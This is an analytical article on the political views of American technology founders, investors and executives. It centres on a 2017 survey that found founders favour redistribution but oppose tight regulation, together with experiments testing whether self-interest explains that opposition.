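# Political attitudes of technology entrepreneurs and the rightward shift among Silicon Valley leaders

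## Who the technology leaders are and what the political terms mean

Technology entrepreneurs are people who start or run companies in fields such as software, electronics and internet services. Many American ones work in or near Silicon Valley, the region south of San Francisco whose name is also used for the whole industry. Their politics have two reputations that seem to conflict but can both be accurate, because they describe different people. Political scientists who surveyed founders in 2017 found mostly Democrats, who wanted higher taxes on the rich but less regulation of business. News coverage since 2024 has centred on a much smaller set of executives and investors who endorsed Donald Trump or courted him after he won.

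### Four groups under one name

Founders are by far the least famous of the leaders, and the typical founder is not a billionaire. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) uses records on about 180,000 founders of American companies that took venture capital between 1987 and 2021. About 84% of them ultimately got nothing for their shares, while the top 2% received 80% of the total value. Surveys of founders usually include people who run a technology company they didn't start, so the word "founder" covers them too.

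Kohut's *Tech oligarchs in the US* lists the twelve biggest American technology companies by stock-market value in June 2026 and their chief executives. There are only eleven executives because Elon Musk is listed for both SpaceX and Tesla. Some founded their companies, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Others, such as Sundar Pichai of Google's parent Alphabet and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, are career managers who rose to the top of companies founded by other people.

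Venture capitalists invest other people's money in young companies in return for shares. The *2026 Yearbook* of their trade body, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026), counts 2,984 such firms in the United States. Ten funds raised about a third of all new venture money in 2025, and PitchBook (2026) puts the top five firms' share at 73.1% in the first quarter of 2026. A well-known investor like Marc Andreessen is therefore not typical of venture capitalists, just as Zuckerberg is not typical of founders.

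Employees are the largest group, and they vary widely. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) describes well-paid engineers and analysts working alongside warehouse staff, drivers and data labellers, many of them on temporary contracts. *Unique values among workers in tech*, published by the Institute for Futures Studies, summarises political scientist Niels Selling's comparison of technology workers with employees in other industries. Only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal than technology workers, and no sector's employees were more hostile to the establishment. Technology's leaders were less conservative than leaders in other sectors, but the gap between them and their staff was the fourth largest of eighteen sectors. Part of this pattern may be specific to the United States. *Let that sink in*, a study of European and international surveys, found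 that technology workers abroad were also culturally liberal but did not share the Americans' economic views or distrust of the establishment.

The groups overlap among their most prominent members. Andreessen founded a software company before becoming an investor, and Musk is both a founder and a chief executive. The few dozen leaders whose political moves make the news come from the first three groups but are not representative of any of them.

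### How some of them gain wealth and control

A venture fund pools money from pension funds, university endowments and rich families, then buys shares in companies too young and risky for a bank loan. Each round of funding creates new shares, so the founders end up owning a smaller percentage of the company. Suppose two founders own half a company each, and investors buy a fifth of it in each of three rounds. Together the founders then own 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the company, roughly a quarter each.

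Most of the money comes at the exit, when a larger company buys the start-up or its shares list on a stock exchange. Investors usually have a contractual right to be paid first. Azevedo and colleagues found that in 74% of cases nothing was left for any founder, because the company had failed or the investors took all the proceeds. In the other 26%, an individual founder still had a 38% chance of having left early and got nothing. Only 16% of founders therefore made any money, and very few of those made fortunes large enough to matter in national politics.

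Investors influence which companies exist. American start-ups raised $320 billion in 2025, according to the National Venture Capital Association, and 65.4% of it went to AI companies.

A founder can control a company without owning most of it. A company with dual-class shares sells shares with one vote each to the public and reserves shares with more votes, often ten each, for insiders. If all of a founder's shares carry ten votes and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only about 9% of the shares to hold half the votes. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Musk has a claim on about 42% of the profits of SpaceX, which now also develops AI, and holds more than 80% of the votes. Alphabet, Meta and Palantir also have more than one class of shares, according to Reuters' *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026).

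Dual-class shares used to be unusual among newly listed technology firms. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 18 firms with them among the 261 that listed in 2000 (6.9%), and 15 among the 31 that listed in 2025 (48%). The percentage varies a lot from year to year when so few firms list, but it has been above 35% every year since 2017.

Supporters say that dual-class shares protect founders with long-term plans from impatient investors, while critics say they protect bad managers just as well. The evidence on this dispute is thin. Adams and Ferreira found no sign that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others. For politics, though, executives' protection while in office matters more. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes, so he can take a stand that most other shareholders dislike without being voted out. Nadella has no such protection,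 and neither does Musk at Tesla, which has a single class of shares.

### Why left and right are not enough

In American usage, a "liberal" is someone left of centre, who normally wants more redistribution and more regulation. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports on the 2017 founder survey. It splits political opinion into four areas and measures each separately.

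| Policy area | Some of the questions | Liberal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Taxes on incomes above $250,000 and $1 million; universal health care; spending on the poor | More |
| Regulation | Treating Uber like taxis and gig workers like regular workers; whether it is too hard to fire people; rules for drones and self-driving cars | More rules, stronger job protection |
| Social issues | Same-sex marriage, abortion, gun control, the death penalty | For the first three, against the last |
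| Openness to trade and immigration | Free trade agreements; level of immigration; attention to problems overseas | More open |

The researchers converted each answer to a number between 0 and 1, with 1 the most liberal, and averaged the answers within each area. Each person therefore gets four scores, and can be more liberal in one area than in another.

A single left-right scale works when people's positions in one area predict their positions in others. Among the donors and ordinary voters whom Broockman and colleagues surveyed for comparison, the groups that wanted more redistribution also wanted more regulation. Most founders, however, supported taxing the wealthy to pay for social programmes but opposed tight regulation of business. On these two questions, "left" means supporting both and "right" means opposing both, and American politics has no common name for the founders' combination.

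"Libertarian" describes technology leaders poorly, though it is the label journalists have used most often. Libertarians want the state out of both economic and private life. The survey tested for this with a question about whether people would like to live in a society whose government provides only defence and police. Someone who wants fewer rules for Uber but also wants the state to guarantee health care to everyone is not a libertarian in that sense.

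The populist right is the movement around Trump, which sets ordinary people against established elites and puts national interests ahead of global ones. Most founders disagree with it on trade and immigration. Gregory Ferenstein, one of the survey's authors, wrote in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley’s long-term politics* that Silicon Valley was in some ways the opposite of Trumpism. Kohut also describes a strand of the movement, led by Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, that resents the influence of a "tech oligarchy". The "tech right" means technology executives and investors who publicly support the Republicans or the populist right. It is an alliance between groups that disagree, so a person can join it over taxes or AI rules without wanting tariffs.

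### The industry's politics before 2016

The personal computer industry grew up alongside the Californian counterculture, and some people belonged to both. In *The Californian Ideology*, the London media theorists Barbrook and Cameron (1995) gave that name to what they thought had resulted, a blend of hippie distrust of authority, free-market economics and a belief that technology would settle political questions by itself. They saw a contradiction in it, because some of its proponents expected computer networks to bring direct democracy and a gift economy, while others, led by *Wired* magazine, expected a perfect market in which the state would wither away. They also pointed out that the supposedly self-made industry had relied for decades on government research money and defence contracts.

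The essay became a standard reference, to Barbrook's surprise. He told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron wrote it to promote a new master's degree and were too busy to do research in the Bay Area, so they relied on books, magazines and the internet. The title, which they took from Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*, meant that such ideas could only have arisen in California, not that everyone there held them. The essay is good evidence of the ideas promoted by the industry's gurus and in its magazines in 1995, but it is a poor guide to how people in the industry voted. It placed high-tech business squarely inside the Republican coalition of the day, whereas campaign gifts from technology employees and from the industry's richest people long favoured Democrats, as Broockman and colleagues show.

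The Democrats had courted technology leaders. Bill Clinton signed the 1996 law whose Section 230 shields websites from liability for what their users post, and in 1997 his administration issued a framework for electronic commerce based on the principle that the private sector should lead. The ties became closer under Barack Obama. Kohut attributes this to Obama's 2008 campaign, which used new technology on a scale no candidate had tried before, and to the financial crisis, which had made Wall Street an embarrassing source of money when technology entrepreneurs looked like a cleaner one. Two court rulings in 2010 then opened the way to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. This made very rich supporters more valuable to both parties. The industry could also mobilise its users. In 2012 Google, Wikipedia and other sites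 asked visitors to write to Congress against a copyright bill, and support for the bill collapsed.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Malhotra (2023), who also co-wrote the founder survey, describes two ways to study Silicon Valley's politics. One can read its thinkers or see where its business leaders fall within the existing divisions in American politics. Malhotra prefers the second approach because the thinkers' more exotic ideas may never become policy. That concern is reasonable for founders in general, but less convincing for the few who are rich enough to act on an exotic idea on their own.

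Surveys are the only good way to learn what thousands of little-known founders think about each issue, but the results depend on who answers and when. About 16% of the founders contacted in 2017 replied, all during one week in February, and those whose companies had shut down were harder to reach. A random sample of founders will also almost never include anyone as prominent as Musk or Zuckerberg, so even a perfect survey would reveal little about such leaders.

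An experiment inside a survey can reveal more about why people hold an opinion. Researchers randomly split the sample in half and give each half a different version of a question, for instance one about Uber's prices and one about a florist's. Any difference in the answers, beyond chance, must come from the wording. But researchers are still recording what people say on a form when they have nothing at stake.

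Donations are useful evidence of political views because they cost money and federal law requires campaigns to name anyone who gives more than $200. But the results depend on whether one counts donors or dollars. If 999 engineers each give $1,000 to Democrats and one investor gives $10 million to Republicans, 99.9% of the donors support Democrats, but 91% of the money goes to Republicans. Donors may also give to gain access to politicians, so a donation does not necessarily reflect the donor's beliefs, and some political non-profits never disclose their donors.

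The best material on individual leaders is a case history, a dated record of what someone said and did. It can show whether a change came before or after an election, a lawsuit or a tax proposal. Motives are harder to establish. Andreessen has said that a proposed tax on unrealised gains, meaning rises in the value of shares not yet sold, was the deciding factor in backing Trump in 2024. His account is useful, but people are not always reliable about their own reasons, and one investor's account cannot be assumed to apply to partners at other firms.

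Companies' actions matter to the public whatever their leaders privately think. Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021, and four years later leading technology chief executives attended his inauguration. This change in conduct does not establish that the leaders' convictions changed, because companies also respond to regulators, customers and their own staff. Google, for example, faced an employee petition in 2018 against its military work on Project Maven.

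Tests of AI models are the newest kind of evidence. Researchers ask a model the same political questions many times and score its answers to measure its political slant. The score can change if the questions are worded differently or asked in a conversation instead of a questionnaire. A slant can come from the text the model learned from, the people who rated its answers during training or the instructions its developer wrote, among other sources. Attributing it to an owner's politics requires further evidence, such as a documented instruction or a change in the answers right after the owner stepped in.

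## What the 2017 survey of founders found

Before 2017 there was almost no data on Silicon Valley's politics, though there were plenty of theories. Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, told Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’*, that the idea for a survey came from a conversation with a former technology journalist at a club for industry insiders. The survey that Broockman and colleagues then ran is nearly ten years old, but it is still the best evidence of what ordinary founders want from government.

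### Who answered

To find founders to survey, the researchers drew a random sample of 8,499 people listed as founders or chief executives in 2013 on Crunchbase, a commercial database of technology companies and the people behind them. They tested questions on some of these people and registered their predictions and planned analysis before emailing the main survey to 4,245 others. Registering a plan stops researchers from trying many ways of grouping the questions and publishing whichever looks best.

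Of those 4,245 people, 691 (16%) replied. The researchers left out 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, which left 603. With a random sample of that size, chance alone can move a percentage by about 4 points either way.

Most respondents were millionaires, and their companies had together raised more than $19.6 billion in investment. The typical respondent had founded a technology company of about 100 people and was still running it. The company size is approximate because respondents chose from ranges such as 11 to 100 employees.

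The researchers put the same questions to two other groups in the same week, the last of February 2017. They wrote to 16,400 political party donors, deliberately including many from the top 1%, and 1,152 completed the survey. They also surveyed 1,636 members of the public, with quotas for education, gender, race and party. Nearly everyone answered within days of each other, so differences between the groups can't merely be reactions to different news.

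### How the scores work

The redistribution score is the average of a person's answers to five questions. For example, someone who strongly supports both taxes on high incomes (1 each), somewhat supports universal health care and programmes for the poor (say 0.67 each), and wants federal spending on the poor to stay the same (0.5) would score 0.77. If the same person had answered "don't know" to the last question, the researchers would have ignored it and averaged the other four, giving 0.83.

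The scores are good for comparing groups but mean little by themselves. A score of 0.5 is the midpoint of the available answers, not the centre of American opinion. Every question also counts equally, which matters most for regulation, where five of the seven questions are about Uber, gig workers, drones, self-driving cars and internet companies. The regulation score therefore mostly reflects views on the founders' own industry. But the researchers asked separately about finance, health insurance, and oil and gas, and founders were more opposed to regulation than Democrats there too.

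### Taxes, trade and social issues

Among the founders, 75.2% had supported Hillary Clinton in the 2016 presidential election and 8.8% had supported Trump, while 61.3% identified as Democrats and 14.1% as Republicans. Only about 53 founders had supported Trump, too few for us to learn much about how they differed from the rest.

The founders' views on taxes surprised people most, since many respondents were rich enough to expect to pay more themselves. Among the founders, 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, 76% supported higher taxes on incomes above $250,000, and 82% supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. A majority strongly supported each of these policies. Three-quarters backed federal programmes that benefit only the poor, and 59% wanted the government to spend more on the poor, while only 6% wanted it to spend less.

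On redistribution, founders scored about the same as Democratic voters and donors, and were clearly more liberal only than independents, Republicans and the millionaires in the public sample. That is striking for a group in which nearly four in ten people weren't Democrats. But it is a bit weaker than what Malhotra told Gelfand, which was that founders were more liberal than traditional Democrats on the issue.

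Other answers clarify what kind of redistribution the founders had in mind. Ferenstein, writing for Brookings, reported that 80% of them would put economic growth ahead of policies that ensured equality but held growth back. He thought they cared more about raising general living standards than about closing the gap between groups. The typical founder was happy for the state to fund social programmes but preferred that someone else run them. On a five-point scale, founders rated privately run programmes about 0.4 points above government-run ones, much as ordinary Republicans did, while Democratic donors preferred government-run ones by about 1.3 points.

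Because a person can favour higher taxes and still vote on some other issue, the researchers asked founders in one of the pilot surveys to choose the three policy areas that mattered most to them. Founders were more likely than the public to choose areas such as education, the environment, infrastructure and health care, and, if anything, less likely to choose taxes. There is no sign that their support for redistribution was unimportant to them, at least in that period.

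On social issues, founders were as liberal as Democratic donors and more liberal than Democratic voters. Of the founders surveyed, 96% supported same-sex marriage, 82% favoured gun control, 79% regarded abortion as a personal choice and 67% opposed the death penalty.

The founders were also very open to trade and immigration. Free trade agreements had 87% support, and 56% of founders wanted more immigration, 15 points higher than the share of Democratic voters who did. Broockman and colleagues also report that 44% wanted trade policy to put people abroad ahead of Americans. That figure may overstate this preference, because their summary says the question was about whether to put American jobs ahead of foreign ones, and someone can reject that priority without wanting the reverse.

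### Regulation is the exception

The same founders resembled Republicans in their views on business regulation. Of the founders surveyed, 82% said the government should make it easier to fire workers, while most Democratic donors and voters wanted it to be harder. Some 74% of founders wanted labour unions to lose influence, compared with 33% of Democratic voters and 18% of Democratic donors. Some 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis, about 30 percentage points more than in either Democratic group. On the overall regulation score, founders were 0.15 points more conservative than ordinary Republicans and within 0.05 points of Republican donors.

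Averages like these can mislead. A group split between people who want both regulation and redistribution and people who want neither would have middling average scores on each, even if nobody in it wanted one without the other. The researchers also asked each person to choose one of four combinations, which avoids this problem.

| Group | Regulate tightly and redistribute | Redistribute, but don't regulate tightly | Regulate tightly, but don't redistribute | Do neither |
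|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 17.9% | **60.1%** | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

Most founders held the mixed view. The only other group in which a majority chose it was a sample of Stanford computer science students, whom the researchers surveyed a year later. About a third of Democrats, Republicans and millionaires in the public also chose it, as did a third of Democratic donors.

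The table's first two columns together show that 78% of founders wanted to tax the wealthy to fund social programmes, compared with 24% of Republican donors, 90% of Democratic voters and 97% of Democratic donors. Founders were to the right of Democrats on redistribution, as one would expect of a group that included some Republicans.

The 79% of founders who chose "should not tightly regulate" did not necessarily oppose rules in general. Because of the word "tightly", founders who wanted moderate regulation had to choose the same answer as those who wanted hardly any.

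An earlier poll that also drew on Crunchbase suggests which rules founders might accept. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Entrepreneur Survey on Regulatory Threats to Emerging Technologies* (2017), which Ferenstein co-wrote, found that founders were divided over whether the government should be able to restrict or ban certain technologies but liked rules about giving people information. For instance, 72% wanted Congress to override a federal restriction on a company that told customers their genetic risk of disease. When the question added a requirement to explain how uncertain the evidence was, 86% thought consumers should have access to the data. Two groups with an interest in lighter technology regulation sponsored the poll, and some of its wording encouraged respondents to agree, so I would trust the general pattern more than the exact percentages.

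### The label "liberaltarian"

Only 23.5% of founders agreed with the survey's libertarian statement about limiting government to defence and police, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors and 5.1% of Democratic donors.

A surprisingly high 43.8% of ordinary Democrats agreed with the statement. Yet 90% also wanted to tax the wealthy for social programmes, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a third of ordinary Democrats took both positions. Some people evidently liked the idea of being left alone without thinking about what the government would have to stop doing. The question is also a strict test, because many self-described libertarians would keep a few more public services than it allows. However, the pilot surveys provided separate evidence, since very few founders in them described themselves as libertarians.

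Malhotra calls the founders' combination of views "liberal-tarianism", the idea that markets should run freely and some of the proceeds should be redistributed afterwards. Gelfand's interview uses "liberaltarian" for the people who hold these views. The name is slightly misleading because it borrows from libertarianism, which most founders rejected.

A majority of the Democratic donors in the 2017 survey expected technology entrepreneurs to gain influence in the Democratic Party, and almost none expected them to lose it. Malhotra told Gelfand in 2020 that the entrepreneurs would probably reinforce the party's positions on social policy, redistribution and immigration while moving it to the right on regulation. By late 2023, after the Biden administration had become more hostile to the industry, Malhotra was less confident and thought that technology leaders fit poorly into either party and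 would struggle to change one from within.

### How far the results reach

To check whether the low response rate affected the results, the researchers weighted the replies, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matched the full list on known characteristics. The results barely changed, but weighting can't correct for characteristics nobody recorded, such as a dislike of university researchers.

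By a rough calculation, Clinton would have lacked majority support among everyone contacted only if her support among those who didn't reply was below about 45%, or 30 points lower than among those who did. A gap that large is possible but unlikely, and donation records from the period also favoured Democrats.

The sample is more clearly biased towards founders whose companies survived. The list also dates from 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so it could include the founders of today's frontier AI companies only if they had already started or run another company. Rules on firing matter to someone with 100 employees as well as to someone with 100,000, but only the larger employer is likely to face a federal antitrust case or get a phone call from the president.

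The comparison between founders and other rich people is weaker than it looks. Only 4.4% of the public sample, or about 70 people, said they were millionaires, so chance alone can move their percentages by about 12 points either way. The gap between 60.1% and 30.3% in the table exceeds that margin, but smaller differences may not. A net worth of $1 million also put someone in only the top 4% of adults, and many such people own a house and a pension rather than a business. The researchers say they had too little data to compare founders with the wealthy in other industries.

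The survey had no questions about AI as such, which is one of its most important limits. The closest questions concerned self-driving cars, drones and internet companies. A founder who opposed strict rules for delivery drones in 2017 might think differently about a technology that could help someone build a weapon.

The tax questions were also all about income. Successful founders hold most of their wealth in shares, and they normally owe no income tax on a rise in the shares' value until they sell. A founder could therefore, without contradiction, support higher taxes on incomes above $1 million and oppose a tax on unrealised gains or the billionaire tax on California's 2026 ballot.

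### What the richest technology figures write in public

In *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) tried to study the industry's richest people directly. They started with *Forbes* magazine's 2017 list of the 100 richest people in technology, who were worth a total of $1.081 trillion. They approached everyone on the list and got one face-to-face interview.

The researchers relied on published writing. They collected 49,790 tweets from the 30 people on the list of 100 who had verified English-language Twitter accounts, along with the mission statements of 60 charitable foundations. They also read 17 letters from people who had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give at least half of one's wealth to charity. Half of the 100 people were American and 17 came from China, so this group differs from the founders in the 2017 survey in nationality as well as wealth.

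Brockmann and colleagues mostly counted words, ignoring grammar and context, and compared the tweets with an equal number from random American users. Words from a list about merit appeared in 4,633 of the technology figures' tweets and 2,267 of the other users' tweets. The researchers concluded that the technology elite has a more meritocratic worldview, believing more strongly that rewards should go to talent and effort.

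The word list was very broad. It included "value", "edge" and every word beginning with "great", and "great" was one of the two most common words in the technology figures' tweets. An executive can tweet that a new product is great without expressing an opinion about who deserves to be rich. A second, longer list of words about achievement gave a similar result, but people promoting a company would also use those words more often.

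The findings on democracy have the same weakness. Words from the democracy list appeared in 2.7% of technology figures' tweets and 1.4% of other users' tweets. But the list included "popular" and any word beginning with "conferenc", so a tweet announcing a software conference would count.

Brockmann and colleagues also argued that the group's view of democracy was contradictory, based on which kinds of words appeared together in the technology figures' tweets. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.21 between money and power and 0.11 between power and democracy, but only 0.01 between money and democracy. The researchers called this logically inconsistent, because the first two links should imply the third.

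Two correlations as weak as 0.21 and 0.11 barely constrain the third, which could mathematically be anywhere from about −0.95 to 0.99. The corresponding figure for ordinary users was only 0.05, which does not indicate a strong belief that money and democracy go together.

The foundations' mission statements are a little more informative. They are mainly about education and research, yet neither "state" nor "government" is among their 50 most common words. This fits the surveyed founders' preference for privately run programmes, although a charity's mission statement is bound to focus on the charity.

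Brockmann and colleagues acknowledge that public relations staff may have written some of the tweets. They also trained software to tell the technology figures' tweets from other people's, and its best version was right about 84% of the time. This accuracy shows that the group writes distinctively, as would be expected when its members often mention Tesla and Airbnb, but it doesn't show that they share a political programme. Be'ery and Epstein (2025), in *The high-tech elite?*, also give reason for caution about treating the industry as a single class. They found that European technology workers had broadly liberal values but were neither completely distinct from other people nor all alike.

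Brockmann and colleagues didn't measure support for taxes or regulation, so their findings neither confirm nor contradict the founder survey. Other evidence is needed to establish the policy views of the richest people in technology.

### No comparable survey since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of founders since 2024, so there is no direct way to tell whether ordinary founders moved right along with some of the famous ones. In November 2023, Malhotra suspected that technology leaders were becoming more conservative on issues beyond regulation, such as Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech, but called this a conjecture without survey evidence. The 2017 questions didn't cover those issues, so even an exact repeat of the survey would only partly test the idea.

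The closest thing to a later poll of founders is a set of polls of subscribers to The Information, a technology news site. Just before Biden withdrew from the race in July 2024, subscribers favoured him over Trump by 59% to 27%, at a time when prominent venture capitalists were lining up behind Trump. Later that month, they favoured Kamala Harris over Trump by 76% to 19%. In October, about three-quarters of 1,248 respondents planned to vote for Harris. The respondents were self-selected, and many had never founded a company. The polls make it harder to believe that the whole industry had followed its best-known investors, but they can't establish what founders thought.

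A survey of investors from the same summer is even less help, because VCs for Kamala (2024) questioned only the 800 or so venture capitalists who had already signed a pledge to support Harris. The survey can show why they backed her, but not how many other investors did.

Voter registration records don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. Kovács and Sels (2025), in *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams*, matched 2,292 American founders in Crunchbase to these records and found that people start companies with members of their own party more often than they would by chance. The pattern held after they accounted for age, gender, location and industry. But party registration is a much less detailed measure than the 2017 questions. A registered Democrat might want stronger unions or weaker ones, and the records don't show which.

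## Does self-interest explain founders' opposition to regulation?

Founders might oppose regulation because it costs them money. They might also sincerely believe that markets work better with fewer rules, in which case they should also oppose rules that don't affect them. A founder who cares only about profit will welcome a rule that mainly burdens competitors, while one who objects on principle should oppose it.

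David Broockman told Gelfand he was sure self-interest explained at least some of the founders' views. But he and his co-authors thought values also mattered, and they ran several tests of this.

### The theory of shared predispositions

Broockman and colleagues propose a theory that draws on research on ordinary voters. People have lasting general attitudes, or predispositions, that shape their opinions on particular policies. The same attitudes influence which careers people choose and how well they do in them. An industry may therefore attract people who already think alike, and working in it may make them more alike. Its leaders would then share political views even on matters where they had no money at stake.

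Each predisposition should affect a different policy area, so an industry's leaders could be liberal in one area and conservative in another. The researchers registered four predictions before the main survey.

| Predisposition | How the survey measured it | Policy area it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism, a preference for obedience and conformity | Which qualities matter more in a child, such as curiosity or good manners | Social issues |
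| Cosmopolitanism, a sense of belonging to the wider world | Feeling like a citizen of the world, holding a passport, foreign travel, eating sushi | Trade and immigration |
| Racial resentment | Whether black Americans have got less than they deserve, or need to try harder | Redistribution |
| A favourable view of markets and entrepreneurs | Whether entrepreneurs get too much credit compared with ordinary workers | Regulation |

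Largely as predicted, founders showed low authoritarianism and racial resentment and high cosmopolitanism, and they viewed entrepreneurs about as favourably as Republican donors did. But founders are entrepreneurs themselves, so their high opinion of entrepreneurs is not strong evidence of a general belief in markets.

The links between predispositions and policies were also fairly weak. Among the public, views of entrepreneurs accounted for about 9% of the variation in opposition to regulation, and racial resentment for only 2% of the variation in support for redistribution. Even if the theory is right, most of the disagreement about these policies must have other causes, unless the survey's short questions measured the predispositions badly.

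Founders' backgrounds don't explain much of the difference either. On the survey's 0-to-1 scale, founders were 0.24 points more opposed to regulation than ordinary Democrats. Among people of similar education, gender, age and income, the gap was still 0.20. It was also about the same between founders and Democrats in the same zip code.

### Uber and the florists

Uber raises its fares when demand is high, a practice known as surge pricing. The researchers asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to do this on a holiday, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday, when demand is high. If founders were only defending a technology company, they should have been less tolerant of the florists than of Uber.

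Among founders, 93% called Uber's pricing fair and 96% called florists' price rises fair. Among the public, 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the florists' price rises were unfair. Founders who identified as Democrats answered almost exactly as other founders did, so a Republican minority doesn't explain the result.

This is good evidence that founders accept letting prices rise with demand, but much weaker evidence that they have no loyalty to their own industry. Because 96% of founders approved of the florists' price increases, any extra sympathy for Uber could add at most 4 points, so the experiment could hardly have detected it.

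The donors' answers suggest that founders may have had some extra sympathy for Uber. Among Democratic donors, 79% thought the florists' pricing was fair but only 65% thought Uber's was. Among Republican donors, the figures were 95% and 79%. Both groups were about 15 points less tolerant of Uber than of the florists, while founders were only 3 points less tolerant. Loyalty to a technology company could explain this difference, but so could a better understanding of surge pricing, since higher fares also bring more drivers onto the road.

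The question was also about whether a price is fair. Someone can think a price is unfair without wanting the government to forbid it, or vice versa.

### Naming the industry

In another experiment, participants rated their agreement with the statement that government regulation does more harm than good. The researchers randomly varied whether the statement referred to business in general, the technology industry, the financial industry or the pharmaceutical industry. Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), so a higher number means more opposition to regulation.

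| Regulation of … does more harm than good | Founders | Democratic donors | Democrats in the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 2.61 | 1.67 | 2.58 |
| The technology industry | 2.89 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| The financial industry | 2.11 | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| The pharmaceutical industry | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.48 |

Founders were 0.28 points more hostile to regulating the technology industry than to regulating business in general. The difference was 0.46 points among Democratic donors and 0.19 among ordinary Democrats. Since people with no stake in the industry also thought that regulating it was more harmful, the founders' difference is not clear evidence of self-interest.

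The experiment can't rule out that naming technology raised founders' hostility modestly more than it raised ordinary Democrats'. Only 439 founders took part, or about 110 for each version of the statement, and the margins of error allow for an extra increase of up to about 0.36 points.

Other results in the table fit poorly with the idea that founders generally oppose regulation. Their views on regulating business in general differed from those of ordinary Democrats by only 0.03 points, well within chance. They were less hostile than ordinary Democrats to regulating finance and pharmaceuticals, by about a quarter of a point on each. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that neither of the last two gaps is likely to be due to chance.

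The researchers then compared views on regulation in six areas, an analysis they added after a peer reviewer's comment. They had asked everyone whether regulation of drones, self-driving cars and internet companies' handling of data, as well as finance, health insurance, and oil and gas, should increase, stay the same or decrease. They scored "increase" as 0, "stay the same" as 0.5 and "decrease" as 1.

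Founders were 0.083 points more opposed than Democrats to regulating industries outside technology. For technology regulation, the gap was only 0.012 points larger. That difference is not statistically significant, and the margin of error makes a difference of more than about 0.04 points unlikely. This is the best evidence in the survey against the idea that founders simply make an exception for their own industry.

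However, few founders make drones or self-driving cars. The founder of an accounting software company has little to gain from looser rules for either, so the comparison is a better test of loyalty to the industry than of concern for one's own profits.

The 0.083-point gap is also hard to interpret because the researchers combined Democratic donors with ordinary Democrats, and donors were far more favourable to regulation (see the table above). Much of the gap may therefore be between founders and donors, which would explain why founders seem more opposed to regulating finance in this comparison but less opposed in the wording experiment.

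Founders opposed regulation more than Democrats did, but they did not want deregulation across the board. On a scale where 0.5 means keeping regulation as it was and lower scores mean wanting more, they averaged about 0.28 outside technology and 0.35 inside it. Averaged over each set of three areas, the share of founders who wanted more regulation exceeded the share who wanted less by about 43 percentage points outside technology and 30 points inside it.

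### Labour rules and the interests of employers

The gap between founders and Democrats is widest on rules about workers, reaching about 50 percentage points on whether the government should make firing easier. These are also the rules that affect employers most directly. Employers in any industry have a reason to want easier firing, so comparing technology with other industries can't detect this kind of self-interest.

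The researchers asked founders about either private-sector unions or public-sector unions, chosen at random. 76% wanted private-sector unions to lose influence, and 72% wanted the same for public-sector unions, even though those represent government workers, whom founders don't employ. This suggests that founders dislike unions in general. But public-sector unions also campaign for politicians who support stronger labour laws, so founders could have a practical reason to want them weaker too.

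A general belief in markets can itself serve founders' interests, because people who own companies benefit when the public thinks that markets are fair and entrepreneurs deserve their rewards. A founder may hold those beliefs sincerely and still have adopted them partly because they were convenient. A founder loses no money by agreeing that a florist may raise prices, so that answer doesn't show whether the founder would keep the belief if it meant losing money.

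A better test would use a policy that helps technology companies but departs from free markets, so that founders' free-market principles would conflict with their financial interests. The researchers planned a similar test, with a question in their registered plan that asked about special tax breaks and varied whether technology companies or other companies would receive them. They expected founders to be more favorable to the tax breaks for technology companies, and wrote that this would show self-interest or group loyalty. Neither the published article nor its appendix appears to report the result.

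### Stanford students

If an industry attracts people with particular attitudes, those attitudes should be visible before they start work. In March 2018 the researchers gave the same survey to undergraduates at Stanford, which produces more founders of funded technology companies than any other American university. They received replies from 158 computer science majors and 76 biology majors, about half of those invited in each group. They included biology majors to see whether any pattern was common to science students in general.

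Among the computer science majors, 57% chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39% of the biology majors. The samples were small, so the true gap could be from about 5 to 31 percentage points. But the computer science figure is close to the 60% of founders who did, and most of these students had not yet had a chance to run a company.

Computer science majors resembled founders less on other questions. On the overall scale of opposition to regulation, biology majors scored 0.38, computer science majors 0.46 and founders 0.60, which puts the computer science majors only just over a third of the way from the biology majors to the founders.

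They agreed with founders almost completely about prices, and 94% thought the florists' price rises were fair. But only about 26% wanted private-sector unions to have less influence, compared with 76% of founders and about 20% of biology majors. Founders' dislike of unions seems either to develop mostly after university or to be much more common among the few students who go on to start companies.

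Students' views may also reflect the careers they expect to have. Broockman and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that students thinking about their future wealth should have opposed taxing the wealthy, which they didn't, and would have had no reason to side with florists. This is a good answer to the idea that students were calculating their future income, but it's less convincing against the possibility that students pick up the outlook of an industry they hope to join, especially at a university in the middle of Silicon Valley.

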